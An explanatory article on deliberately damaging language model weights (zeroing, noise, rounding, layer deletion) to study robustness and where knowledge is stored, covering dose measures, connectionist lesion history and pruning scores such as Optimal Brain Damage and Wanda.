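# Deliberate damage to language model parameters as a test of robustness and of where knowledge is stored

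## What damaging a language model means and why researchers do it

A language model is a program that predicts text one piece at a time. Its predictions depend on a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which are adjusted during training and then stay fixed. In a damage experiment, researchers alter some of these numbers in a trained model, usually by setting them to zero but sometimes by adding random noise or deleting whole blocks, and measure what the model can no longer do. Damage confined to a chosen part is called a lesion, a term from neurology. The comparison with brain injury is older than today's language models. Psychologists and computer scientists were lesioning small artificial networks in the 1980s.

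Engineers damage language models to learn how many weights a model can lose, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks produce their outputs, do it to learn which parts do what. Some psychologists and neurologists want a system they can damage at will because they cannot deliberately injure patients.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The embedding matrix holds one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and the model starts by looking up the row for each token in the text. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that many damage experiments use, this matrix has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers, or about 38.6 million parameters.

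Each token's row then travels as a vector through a stack of layers. A layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and both work by addition. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the step as

$$x^{\ell} = x^{\ell-1} + a^{\ell} + m^{\ell}$$

where $x^{\ell}$ is the token's vector after layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ the attention update and $m^{\ell}$ the feed-forward update. The route by which the old vector passes through unchanged is the residual connection, and the running total is the residual stream. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) compares the stream to a bank of sliders, one for each property a token might have, which attention and feed-forward layers push up or down. For anyone planning a lesion, the plus signs matter a good deal. If a layer contributes nothing, the vector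 simply arrives at the next layer as it was, so deleting a layer does not cut the model in two.

Attention is the only part that moves information between tokens. It consists of attention heads that work in parallel, each with its own share of four matrices. The query matrix turns the current token's vector into a query, and the key matrix turns every available token's vector into a key. The better the query matches a token's key, the more weight that token gets. The value matrix produces the content that the head passes on in proportion to these weights, and the output matrix writes the result back into the residual stream. Damage to the query or key matrix therefore makes the head give weight to the wrong tokens, whereas damage to the value or output matrix corrupts the information it passes on.

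The feed-forward layer, or MLP, works on each token separately. Its up matrix expands the token's vector into a longer list of intermediate values, and its down matrix compresses the result back to the original length. Most recent models add a gate matrix, which computes a second list of the same length as the first. The layer multiplies the two lists entry by entry, which keeps some intermediate values and shrinks others to almost nothing. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward layer with many, called experts, and a small component called the router sends each token through only a few of them.

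After the last layer, a prediction head converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Some models reuse the embedding matrix for this, so damaging one of its rows affects the corresponding token both as input and as possible output.

### One prompt, followed through

A model with the relevant knowledge continues the prompt "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". Geva and colleagues studied about 1,200 prompts of this kind in each of two older models, a 48-layer GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and the 28-layer GPT-J with 6 billion.

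The researchers found that feed-forward updates in the early layers add information associated with the subject to the vector at the subject's last token (here "Music"). They saw this by converting the intermediate vector into token scores as if it were the final one. For the subject "Iron Man", the highest-scoring tokens in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers of both models, close to half of the fifty top-scoring tokens were words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. When the researchers scored the average of the subject's raw embeddings instead, the figure was about 4 percent in GPT-2, so most of this information is added after the embedding matrix.

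Attention carries information about the relation, "is owned by", to the last position in the prompt. In later layers, attention heads at that position extract the matching attribute from the subject's vector, which raises the probability of "Apple". The extraction took this form in roughly 70 percent of the predictions.

*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) examines the roles of attention heads in more detail, using prompts of the form "X plays the sport of". Some heads attend to the athlete's name and retrieve that athlete's attributes, relevant or not. Others attend to the relation and raise the scores of sports in general, without favoring the right one. Mixed heads do both, and the model's answer comes from the sum of these contributions. Removing one of these heads takes away one term of the sum, and the right answer may well still have the highest score.

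### Parameters and activations

The matrices in this walk-through are parameters, which are the same for every text. The vectors, attention weights and updates are activations, which the model computes anew for each prompt. In *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton made the same distinction for the networks of 1986, which store the connection strengths needed to recreate patterns rather than copies of the patterns themselves.

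Interfering with activations can resemble damaging parameters mathematically, but its effects are temporary. To test the feed-forward layers, Geva and colleagues set $m^{\ell}$ to zero at the last subject token in ten consecutive layers. This left the weights unchanged, so the next prompt ran normally. Zeroing the down matrices of the same layers would also make $m^{\ell}$ zero at that token (leaving aside any constant terms), but it would do the same at every other token and in every later text, including texts on unrelated subjects. An activation experiment can therefore isolate what a part contributes to one answer, whereas an experimenter who damages parameters has a different model and must find out everything that has changed.

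Some lesions don't affect every text. A lesion in one expert directly affects only the tokens that the router sends to it, and a lesion in one token's row of the embedding matrix may not affect a text if that token neither appears in it nor is a likely prediction. If a test set doesn't exercise the damaged part, the model will look robust.

### Perplexity

The commonest overall measure of harm is perplexity, which expresses how badly a model predicts a text. Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gives them, as each comes up, probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, its cube root is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse of that, 4. On average the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among four equally likely tokens. If a lesion lowers the probabilities to 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, perplexity doubles to 8. For a text of $N$ tokens the general formula is

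$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Comparisons between models can use the same number: Li, Knopman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-D*, told transcripts of people with dementia from those of healthy speakers by the ratio between the perplexities of an intact GPT-2 and a damaged copy.

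Perplexity averages over all the tokens in a text, so it can hide a large change in one of them. Suppose a 100-token text has a perplexity of 4, and one token is the answer to a factual question. If a lesion cuts that token's probability from 1/2 to 1/1,000 and leaves the other 99 probabilities unchanged, the model has almost lost the fact, but perplexity rises only to about 4.26.

### What such an experiment can ask

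The simplest question is how much damage a model can take and still perform well. Researchers increase the damage step by step, for instance by setting a larger share of the weights to zero, and record the point at which performance breaks down. They can choose where to damage the model at random because they are studying the effect of the amount.

To find out which parts of a model a task depends on, researchers keep the amount of damage constant and vary its location. They hope to find a dissociation, in which a lesion impairs one ability much more than another. A double dissociation, in which a second lesion elsewhere does the reverse, is even better.

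Researchers can also examine what kind of error the damage causes. A damaged model that completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Google" has retained the information that the answer is a technology company, while one that repeats "the the the" has lost something else, or a lot more. The accuracy score is zero in both cases. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) bases its whole method on this kind of difference, scoring the output of lesioned models for symptoms of aphasia, the language disorders that follow brain damage.

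These questions need separate answers because a model may tolerate losing many weights at random and still depend on a small group of them. Two lesions that raise perplexity equally may also cause quite different mistakes.

### Why a failed task does not locate the knowledge

If a lesion makes a model unable to name the owner of Beats Music, the damaged part may have stored the fact or only carried it. When Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last position to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the correct answer fell by up to 60 percent, even though the subject's vector, with its associations, was still present. They state that this test finds where information travels, not where it is located. The attention heads that extract the answer also often encode links between subjects and attributes in their own parameters, and in those cases carrying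 and storing can't be cleanly separated.

Different tests of the same part can also give conflicting results. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) ran several activation tests on 17 models. They first added noise to the subject's embedding, which made the right answer less likely, and then restored one part's activation to its undisturbed value to see how much the answer recovered. Restoring early feed-forward layers helped most in GPT and LLaMA models, in line with earlier work, while restoring early attention helped most in Qwen and DeepSeek models. (The DeepSeek model in their main comparison is a retrained Qwen network, so this is closer to one exception than two.) They then restored a hidden state while holding one part at its disturbed value. In GPT and LLaMA models, holding back an early feed-forward layer removed much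 of the benefit. In Qwen and DeepSeek models, holding back early attention made hardly any difference, even though restoring it had helped most in the first test.

Choe and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the method, which they argue does not fully suppress attention's influence. When they instead zeroed the outputs of five consecutive layers, early attention again appeared more important than the feed-forward layers in the Qwen-based models. They may be right, but the disagreement could also arise because a part can be enough to restore an answer without being needed for it, if other parts can supply the same information. Either way, a claim such as "this model stores facts in its early feed-forward layers" depends on the model family and the test used.

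Parameter lesions have all of these problems and one more. They push the model into internal states that never arose in training, and its behavior in those states may reveal little about what the missing part normally does. Roll and colleagues therefore treat a lesioned model's errors as the result of a stress test, not as a description of the damaged part's ordinary function. If the model still answers correctly, the damaged part may nonetheless have stored the fact. Another part may have stored it too, or the remaining parts may have compensated, which researchers call self-repair.

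To show that the damaged parameters stored a fact, researchers need more evidence than a wrong answer from the damaged model. At a minimum, the model should still be able to give the answer when the prompt contains it. If it can't, the damage may have broken its ability to answer questions at all.

### Graceful degradation and the lesioned reading network

The expectation that a network should survive damage comes from connectionism, the 1980s research program that modeled the mind with networks of simple units. Connectionists called this property graceful degradation, meaning that performance declines gradually as the input gets worse or the network loses parts.

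A toy network described by McClelland and colleagues shows how memories can survive damage. Four units represent the sight of an object and four its smell, with sixteen connections of strength +0.25 or −0.25 between them. When the sight units are set to the pattern for a rose, each smell unit adds up four contributions, each a quarter of the value it needs. If one sight unit is removed, every smell unit still gets three quarters of its value, with the correct sign. Adding a second set of strengths to the same sixteen connections lets them also store the sight and smell of a steak. Removing a unit then weakens both memories and mixes them slightly, but every smell unit still has the correct sign for either object. Another of their networks has a separate unit for each member of two fictional gangs, so losing one unit would remove one person and leave the others almost untouched. Much of the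 debate in later lesion studies is about whether language models resemble the rose network or the gang network, and for which kinds of knowledge.

In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski damaged a network that linked 20 three-letter words to meanings. Removing one of its 20 intermediate units caused errors in only 1.4 percent of responses on average, according to *Deep Dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993). In 59 percent of those errors, the network gave the exact meaning of another word.

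Neurologists had seen something similar in people with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain damage, who may read "river" as "ocean". Nearly all of them also make visual errors, such as reading "while" as "white", and it was unclear why damage to the processing of meaning should go together with confusions of spelling. To investigate, Hinton and Shallice (1991), in *Lesioning an 'attractor' network*, built a larger network. It learned 40 short words from five categories: indoor objects, animals, body parts, foods and outdoor objects. Letters entered through 28 units, passed through 40 intermediate units and activated a pattern over 68 units for features of meaning, such as "has legs" or "found on farms". Another 60 "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units over several rounds and pulled a roughly correct pattern toward the exact meaning of a known word, a stable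 end point called an attractor.

Hinton and Shallice then removed random units or connections, or added noise to the weights, at a range of severities. They repeated each type of lesion ten times and tested all 40 words. They counted an output as a response only if it was close to the meaning of one word (a cosine similarity above 0.8) and clearly closer to that word than to any other. They counted all other outputs as omissions. They sorted wrong responses into four kinds. For the input "cat", "cot" is a visual error, "dog" is a semantic error, "rat" is both, and "mug" is neither.

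All but one type of lesion produced visual, semantic and mixed errors more often than expected by chance. Damage near the letter units caused relatively more visual errors and damage near the meaning units relatively more semantic ones, but even lesions confined to the clean-up circuit caused some visual errors. A patient who makes both kinds of error therefore need not have two separate injuries, and the mixture alone is weak evidence of where the injury is. After losing all connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units, the network got 40 percent of the words right and gave no scorable response to the rest. Yet in 91.7 percent of those omissions the output was closest to the correct category, compared with 20 percent expected by chance.

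One lesion seemed to show that a category of words had its own place in the network. After damage to the connections running from the clean-up units back to the meaning units, the network still read 75 percent of the food words correctly, compared with 34 percent for the next best category. But when Hinton and Shallice made the same lesion in a second network, trained on the same words with the same design but different random starting weights, the advantage for food did not appear.

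## Choosing the kind and amount of damage

Researchers who damage a transformer can remove parts of it or add noise to its weights, as Hinton and Shallice did with their network, and they have a few more options. Each option has its own measure of severity, such as a percentage of weights, a standard deviation or a number of bits, and this makes studies hard to compare. One quantity works for all of them, the relative change in a matrix's norm:

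$$d = \frac{\lVert W' - W \rVert_F}{\lVert W \rVert_F}$$

The dose is $d = \lVert W' - W \rVert / \lVert W \rVert$, where $W$ is the trained matrix, $W'$ is the damaged one, and the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A matrix with the two entries 3 and 4 has a norm of 5. Zeroing the 3 gives a dose of 0.6, and zeroing the 4 gives 0.8, although each removes half the weights.

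### Zeroing weights

The commonest lesion sets a random share of the weights to zero. Roll and colleagues write it as

$$W' = W \odot M, \qquad M_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(1-s)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. Each entry of the mask $M$ is 0 with probability $s$ and 1 otherwise, so the severity $s$ is the expected share of zeros. The method is easy to understand, and at 100 percent it involves no chance at all.

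If each weight is zeroed with probability $s$, the squared norm of the change is about $s$ times the squared norm of the weights, so $d \approx \sqrt{s}$. Zeroing a random 25 percent gives 0.50, and zeroing a random half gives 0.71. Roll and colleagues used evenly spaced severities of 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent, which all give values of $d$ in the upper half of the range from 0 to 1.

The square-root rule fails when the zeroed weights aren't chosen at random. Pruning usually removes the weights smallest in magnitude, and if the weights follow a normal distribution, the smallest half holds only about 7 percent of the squared norm. Zeroing that half gives a dose of about 0.27, the same as zeroing a random 7 percent of the weights. Zeroing the largest half gives 0.96. A claim that a model survived the loss of half its weights is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which weights were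 removed.

Some researchers object to zero as an unnatural value and put an average in its place:

$$W'_{ij} = M_{ij}W_{ij} + (1-M_{ij})\,\bar{w}$$

Roll and colleagues compared mean replacement with zeroing in a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters. The mean of a whole matrix was so close to zero that the replacement values had only 0.2 percent of the norm of the original weights. They measured the damage by KL divergence, which reflects how far the damaged model's next-token probabilities are from the intact model's. It typically differed by only about 2 percent between replacement and zeroing, though the generated texts still differed. With column means, which had 4.9 percent of the norm, it typically differed by a factor of about 1.5. Whole-matrix means are therefore an easy check on a zeroing result, but the damage they do is nearly the same as zeroing.

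### Whether to rescale the survivors

Random zeroing also shrinks the matrix's outputs, on average by half if half the weights are zeroed. Dropout, a training technique that switches off random units, compensates by dividing the remaining values by $1-s$. Roll and colleagues decided against this because it amplifies the remaining weights, whereas a lesion should only remove something. Rescaling also raises the dose to $\sqrt{s/(1-s)}$, because the remaining weights change too. At 50 percent severity, the dose is 1.00 instead of 0.71.

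If the surviving weights are left unchanged, random zeroing also shrinks the matrix's outputs. In a query or key matrix, smaller outputs produce smaller matching scores, which spread attention more evenly over the tokens regardless of what information the lesion removed. Models that normalize their queries and keys largely avoid this. When a fraction $s$ of the weights is zeroed, a share $s$ of the squared change comes from multiplying the whole matrix by $1-s$, and the rest is random. At 75 percent severity, shrinkage therefore accounts for three quarters of the squared change.

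Unrescaled zeroing is a sensible default for a lesion study. Rescaling suits experiments that measure how much random loss of information a model tolerates at normal output size. An experimenter can separate the effects of lost information and reduced output size by running the lesion both ways and adding a condition that multiplies the intact matrix by $1-s$.

### Adding noise

Noise changes all the chosen weights and removes none. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, draw a matrix $Z$ of independent normal values and compute

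$$W' = W + \gamma\,\lVert W\rVert_F\,\frac{Z}{\lVert Z\rVert_F}$$

The scaling makes the dose exactly $\gamma$ in every matrix, so this kind of damage is the easiest to control. One comparison of ways to train small models used five values of $\gamma$ from 0.009 to 0.025.

Other studies add noise with the same standard deviation to every weight, as *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) does in its theoretical analysis. The relative size of the noise is then its standard deviation divided by the root-mean-square size of the weights. A standard deviation of 0.01 gives a relative size of 0.5 in a matrix whose weights have a root-mean-square size of 0.02, but only 0.1 in a matrix where it is 0.1. Applied to a whole model, such noise therefore makes the largest proportional change to the matrices with the smallest weights.

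Multiplicative noise avoids this by changing each weight in proportion to its size:

$$w' = w(1+\varepsilon), \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0,\sigma)$$

Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, used it on LLaVA 1.6, a 13-billion-parameter model that can name pictures. They varied the standard deviation $\sigma$ from 1.1 to 2.0 and applied the noise to between 10 and 100 percent of the units in one layer. If the affected weights hold a share $f$ of a matrix's squared norm, the dose is about $\sigma\sqrt{f}$.

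Yang and colleagues preferred noise to zeroing because it allows fine gradations of damage and, in their view, preserves the statistical structure of the weights. They also compare it to a uniform weakening of connections, which is how one theory explains naming errors in aphasia. That comparison is doubtful at the noise levels they used, because the noise makes many connections stronger. The norm of the affected weights grows by about 50 to 120 percent, and between 18 and 31 percent of these weights change sign.

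### Truncating, rounding and deleting

Low-rank truncation removes patterns instead of individual weights. Any matrix is a sum $W = \sum_i \lambda_i u_i v_i^\top$, in which each term responds to one direction in the input and writes to one direction in the output, with a strength $\lambda_i$ called its singular value. Truncation keeps the $k$ strongest terms:

$$W' = \sum_{i \le k} \lambda_i u_i v_i^\top, \qquad d = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}}$$

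If a matrix has singular values of 4, 2 and 1, dropping the weakest term gives a dose of 0.22, and dropping the two weakest gives 0.49. Dropping weak terms helps test whether an ability depends on the matrix's strong patterns or its weak ones.

Coarse rounding, or quantization, is what engineers do to store a model in less memory, so its results bear directly on models in use. It also involves no random choice. Dewage, Pensky and De Silva (2026), in *Component Type, Not Reconstruction Error, Predicts Attention Quantization Sensitivity*, round weights in groups of 128 to $b$ bits:

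$$w' = \Delta \cdot \text{round}(w/\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{b-1}-1}$$

Rounding to three bits leaves each weight seven possible values. If the largest weight in a group is 0.06, the step $\Delta$ is 0.02, so a weight of 0.013 becomes 0.02 and one of 0.008 becomes 0. For normally distributed weights, the dose is about 0.12 at four bits and 0.28 at three.

Deletion removes a whole part with a known role. An experimenter deletes an attention head by zeroing its share of the output matrix, so nothing the head computes reaches the residual stream. If a layer has 12 heads whose shares have similar norms, the dose to that matrix is $\sqrt{1/12}$, or about 0.29. Deleting a layer means setting $x^{\ell} = x^{\ell-1}$, which has the same effect as zeroing its output and down matrices. Deletion needs no random mask, but the experimenter can raise the severity only one head or layer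 at a time.

### Comparing published doses

The table lists doses within a single matrix. It assumes normally distributed weights for the rounding and the smallest-half entries.

| Damage | Dose $d$ |
|---|---|
| Scaled noise, $\gamma$ = 0.009 to 0.025 | 0.009 to 0.025 |
| Rounding to four bits | about 0.12 |
| Zeroing the smallest half | about 0.27 |
| Rounding to three bits | about 0.28 |
| Multiplicative noise, $\sigma$ = 1.1, on 10% of weights | 0.35 |
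| Zeroing a random 25% | 0.50 |
| Zeroing a random half | 0.71 |
| Zeroing a random half and doubling the rest | 1.00 |
| Multiplicative noise, $\sigma$ = 2.0, on all weights | 2.00 |

Zeroing a quarter of the weights changes a matrix twenty times as much as the strongest noise that Watts and colleagues used. Zeroing one weight in 1,600 would match that noise. Both Watts and colleagues and Yang and colleagues call their damage Gaussian noise, but the strongest noise in the Yang study is 80 times the strongest in the Watts study.

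Accounting for how much of the model was damaged narrows this gap. Watts and colleagues added noise to every layer, while Yang and colleagues damaged one layer out of 40. If the 40 layers have equal norm, Yang and colleagues' doses come to between 0.055 and 0.32 over the whole model, and the strongest is about 13 times Watts and colleagues' maximum. A study should report both the dose in the damaged matrices and the dose over the whole model.

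An imprecise definition can make an even bigger difference. *FAMPWQ* (2026), a study of which layers tolerate rounding, tests uniform noise between −1 and 1 times a layer's "mean magnitude", but its formula uses the plain mean. If the weights are normally distributed, using the mean magnitude gives a dose of 0.46. Positive and negative weights cancel in the plain mean, so a mean as small as the one Roll and colleagues found in Gemma would give a dose of about 0.001. The study also enlarges a random half of the weights by a factor of up to two. At the maximum, the dose is 0.71, the same as if those weights had been zeroed.

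### Why equal doses can do unequal harm

Doubling a weight and deleting it change the matrix equally in opposite directions, and the model need not suffer equally. Watts and colleagues give the standard approximation for a small change $\Delta\theta$ to the parameters:

$$\text{rise in loss} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2\,\kappa$$

The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and $\kappa$ is the curvature of the loss in the direction of the change. Suppose $\kappa$ is 100 in one direction and 1 in another. A step of length 0.1 in the first direction raises the loss by 0.5, which multiplies perplexity by 1.65. The same step in the second raises the loss by only 0.005, which is barely measurable. Random noise spreads over all directions, so its effect reflects the average curvature. To measure worst-case damage, an experimenter has to find the steepest direction.

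Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem*, derive a rule for when the dose is a fair guide:

$$\text{PPL}(W') \approx \text{PPL}(W) + \sum_l \alpha_l d_l^2$$

Each matrix $l$ has its own constant $\alpha_l$, which doesn't depend on the kind of damage. Doubling the dose in one matrix quadruples the harm, but the same dose in another matrix may do much more or much less. In their rounding experiments, the rule predicted perplexity well down to about three bits. It assumes small doses and a curvature that is roughly the same in every direction within a matrix. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) adds that the relative change in the weights matches the change in a matrix's output only if the matrix's inputs are equally strong in all directions. If an input is nearly always zero, the weights that multiply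 it hardly matter.

Dewage and colleagues tested how well the dose predicts harm. They rounded one attention matrix at a time in nine models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and recorded 3,808 changes in perplexity. At three bits, among matrices of the same type in the same model, the dose typically explained only 4.4 percent of the variation in harm. This doesn't refute the rule of Malinovskii and colleagues, because rounding gave nearly the same dose in every layer, so differences in dose could explain little, and differing constants $\alpha_l$ would produce the remaining variation. In seven of the nine models, value matrices accounted for 38 to 51 percent of the total harm, though they are only one of four types. Weighting each parameter change by the typical squared input raised the explained share from about 6 to 20 percent for value matrices but didn't help for query and key matrices.

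The effects of larger lesions are also uneven. In Llama3-8B, removing layers around 17 and 18 was catastrophic for the model's ability to settle on an answer, while removing layer 19 made almost no difference, according to *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (2026). *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that collapse depends on a sparse, irregularly spread set of critical parameters rather than on the parameter count.

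### Finding a range of severities

A useful range of damage begins where the effect is measurable and ends before scores reach their minimum. Copying the range from another study is risky. Yang and colleagues ran the same grid of doses on four models with 7 billion parameters and got average accuracies from 24 to 73 percent, though differences between the intact models may explain part of this. Roll and colleagues found that zeroing parameters in a single layer caused many symptoms in models with 1 billion parameters but had no detectable effect at 7 billion. A short pilot can find a suitable range for the model being studied.

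1. Measure the intact model and decide which scores mark the two ends. The mildest damage in the study by Yang and colleagues cost 5 to 10 percentage points, and the harshest left 10 to 25 percent of answers correct. On a test with four options, guessing already gives 25 percent, so the upper end must come sooner. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses loss instead, and looks for the noise level at which it has risen by a fixed amount such as 0.5.

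2. Sweep coarsely, roughly tripling the dose each time: 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. For random zeroing, the matching shares are the squares of these numbers, from 0.01 percent to 100 percent. Use test items that won't appear in the main experiment.

3. Add doses where the curve bends. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026), removing neurons from Qwen models did mild harm up to about 15 to 20 percent and much more beyond that. A study that tested only 0, 25 and 50 percent would have missed the bend.

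4. Repeat every random lesion with several masks or noise samples. At 75 percent severity, Roll and colleagues compared damaged outputs by simple features such as length and repetition. Two masks on the same matrix gave outputs almost as different as lesions in two different matrices did, even though the dose was practically identical.

5. To compare kinds or places of damage, match the lesions by effect as well as by dose. Roll and colleagues paired attention and feed-forward lesions that had shifted the next-token probabilities equally far, and the symptoms still differed, which makes a mere difference in severity an unlikely explanation. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) does something similar for activations, by finding a minimum and a maximum effective strength for each kind of disturbance and using them to align the two scales.

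## Choosing which parameters to damage

After deciding on the kind and amount of damage, an experimenter chooses which weights to damage. Random selection requires no knowledge of the model. The other methods use information about the model, usually take more work, and are used to answer different questions.

| Method | Question it answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | What does a typical loss of this size do? | One test run per draw, often with dozens of draws |
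| Sweep | Which single layer, matrix or head does the task need most? | One test run per part |
| Score | Which individual weights would do the most harm if removed? | One forward and backward pass over a sample of texts |
| Learned mask | Which set of weights can remove one ability and spare the others? | One training run per ability |
| Search over combinations | Which parts matter only together? | Grows explosively with the number of parts |

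### Random selection and sweeps

A random lesion is the natural control for a targeted one, but its effect can vary enormously from draw to draw. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 random lesions of OPT-125M, a small language model, in which each stored bit had a 3 in 10,000 chance of flipping. Most left perplexity close to normal, but 26 raised it above 100, and the worst raised it to 6,442. At that rate of 5.2 percent, an experimenter who makes ten draws has a 59 percent chance of seeing no lesion that raises perplexity above 100, and needs 57 draws for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

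In a sweep, the experimenter damages one part at a time and tests the model after each lesion. Sweeping a model with 32 layers and seven matrices per layer takes 224 lesions, or 1,120 with five random masks per matrix. Sweeps are easy to interpret, but they miss parts that can substitute for each other, since removing only one may change nothing.

### Predicting the effect of a deletion

A sweep over individual weights is impractical, because a model with a billion weights would need a billion test runs. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function from its slope and curvature at one point, gives an estimate for every weight without deleting any. If one weight changes by a small amount $\delta$, the loss changes by about $g\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}h\delta^2$. Here $g$ is the gradient, or the slope of the loss as the weight increases, and $h$ is the curvature. Deleting a weight of value $w$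 means setting $\delta = -w$, so

$$\Delta L \approx -gw + \tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$$

Suppose a weight is 0.5, with a gradient of 0.001 and a curvature of 0.2. The gradient term is −0.0005 and the curvature term is 0.025, so deleting the weight raises the loss by 0.0245. Suppose another weight is 2, with the same gradient but a curvature of only 0.001. Its terms are −0.002 and 0.002, so deleting it leaves the loss unchanged. Ranking the weights by magnitude, or by the size of $gw$, would wrongly make the second four times as important as the first.

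In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), Le Cun, Denker and Solla used this expansion to find the weights that a network could most easily spare. An experimenter who wants to do harm can use the same ranking but start with the weights that the network can least spare. The ranking score, $\tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$, depends on three assumptions.

"Optimal Brain Damage" simplifies the Taylor expansion of the loss with three assumptions. The first is that training has converged, so the gradient is zero and its term disappears. The second is that deleting several weights together increases the loss by the sum of the increases from deleting each one alone. This removes the interactions between weights, which would need one curvature value for every pair, or about 6.5 million for the paper's network of 2,600 parameters and $10^{18}$ for a model with a billion. The third is that the loss is nearly quadratic, so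 terms beyond the second order can be dropped even though deleting a weight moves it all the way to zero. Computing the scores then takes about as much work as computing the gradient.

"Optimal Brain Damage" tested its score, a prediction of how much deleting each weight would raise the error, on a network that read handwritten zip code digits. Deleting the weights with the lowest scores first did much less harm than deleting the smallest weights first, and random deletion did so much harm that its curve did not fit on the same graph. The predicted rise in error matched the actual rise until about 30 percent of the parameters were gone. After that, the interactions between parameters and the higher-order terms that the prediction left out became too large to ignore.

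Because weights interact, deleting two together can raise the loss by much more or much less than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose two weights both equal 1, each has a curvature of 1, and the gradient is zero. Deleting either one alone raises the loss by 0.5. Deleting both raises it by 1.9 if their interaction term is 0.9, but by only 0.1 if the term is −0.9, because the effects of the two deletions largely cancel.

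Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1992), found strong interactions in every problem they examined. In a network with nine weights that had learned a simple logical function (XOR), ranking by magnitude and Optimal Brain Damage each picked a weight whose loss no retraining could repair. Their own method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, picked a different weight and adjusted the others to restore perfect performance. Its score is

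$$\frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}}$$

where $H$ is the full matrix of curvatures and $q$ is the weight to delete. This is the rise in error after the other weights have compensated. A lesion leaves the other weights alone, so for a single deletion $\tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$ is actually the better score. Hassibi and Stork's objection matters more for lesions that remove many weights at once. *Optimal Brain Apoptosis* (2025) addresses it by including each weight's interactions with the others in its score.

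### Scores for large language models

The assumption of a zero gradient does not suit most lesion studies of language models. A model that has reached a minimum for its training texts as a whole may not be at a minimum for a set of arithmetic questions. A score for a particular ability should therefore keep the gradient term and use texts that exercise that ability.

Many researchers use the gradient term alone, since one backward pass gives $g$ for every weight. *Activation- and Influence-Aware Ranks (AIR)* (2026) describes it as the only computationally feasible score in this family, but notes that a weight with a small gradient can still matter if the loss curves sharply. The squared gradient is a common stand-in for curvature, and *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning* (2025) also uses it. Researchers have to square the gradients before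 averaging them, because gradients with opposite signs can cancel. For example, a weight with a gradient of +0.4 on one text and −0.4 on another has an average gradient of zero but an average squared gradient of 0.16. Researchers have also used curvature to remove memorized text.

*Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* tests the gradient term, $-gw$, as a way to choose which weights to damage. In LLaMA3.2-3B, masking about 1,500 weights with extreme values of this term, or one in two million, brought accuracy close to zero on most of the tests. Masking the same number of weights chosen by magnitude alone or gradient alone did far less harm. When given a word problem about Greg and his siblings, a damaged Qwen model got stuck repeating "Greg".

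This score doesn't reliably predict how deleting a weight changes the loss. Deleting the weights with the highest values of $-gw$ should raise the loss, and deleting those with the lowest values should lower it. But masking the lowest-scoring weights also made the models collapse, probably because deletion is too large a step for a straight-line approximation. *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* (2020) examines this problem and ways of keeping the steps small. In a lesion study, the simplest safeguard is to use the score to make a shortlist and then measure the effect of each deletion.

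Researchers who prune large models often use the change in a single layer's output in place of the model's loss. Deleting a weight $w$ that multiplies an input $x$ changes the output by $wx$, so the average squared change is $w^2$ times the average of $x^2$. Ranking weights by this average gives the same order as Wanda, a pruning method that multiplies each weight's magnitude by the typical size of its input and compares weights that feed the same output. Wanda needs no gradients. SparseGPT, another pruning method, uses curvature and also adjusts the surviving weights. According to *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026), SparseGPT can process models with about 175 billion parameters in under 4.5 hours.

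Wanda and SparseGPT are much better than magnitude at identifying weights a model can spare. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) reports that removing half the weights of LLaMA-2-7B gives a perplexity of 16.00 when they are chosen by magnitude, 6.92 with Wanda and 7.00 with SparseGPT. For Llama 3.1 405B, *The Sparsity Whisperer* (2026) reports 40.27, 2.75 and 2.59, respectively. These comparisons don't show that the scores are equally accurate at identifying the weights a model needs most. SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights, so its results don't measure the effect of damage alone.

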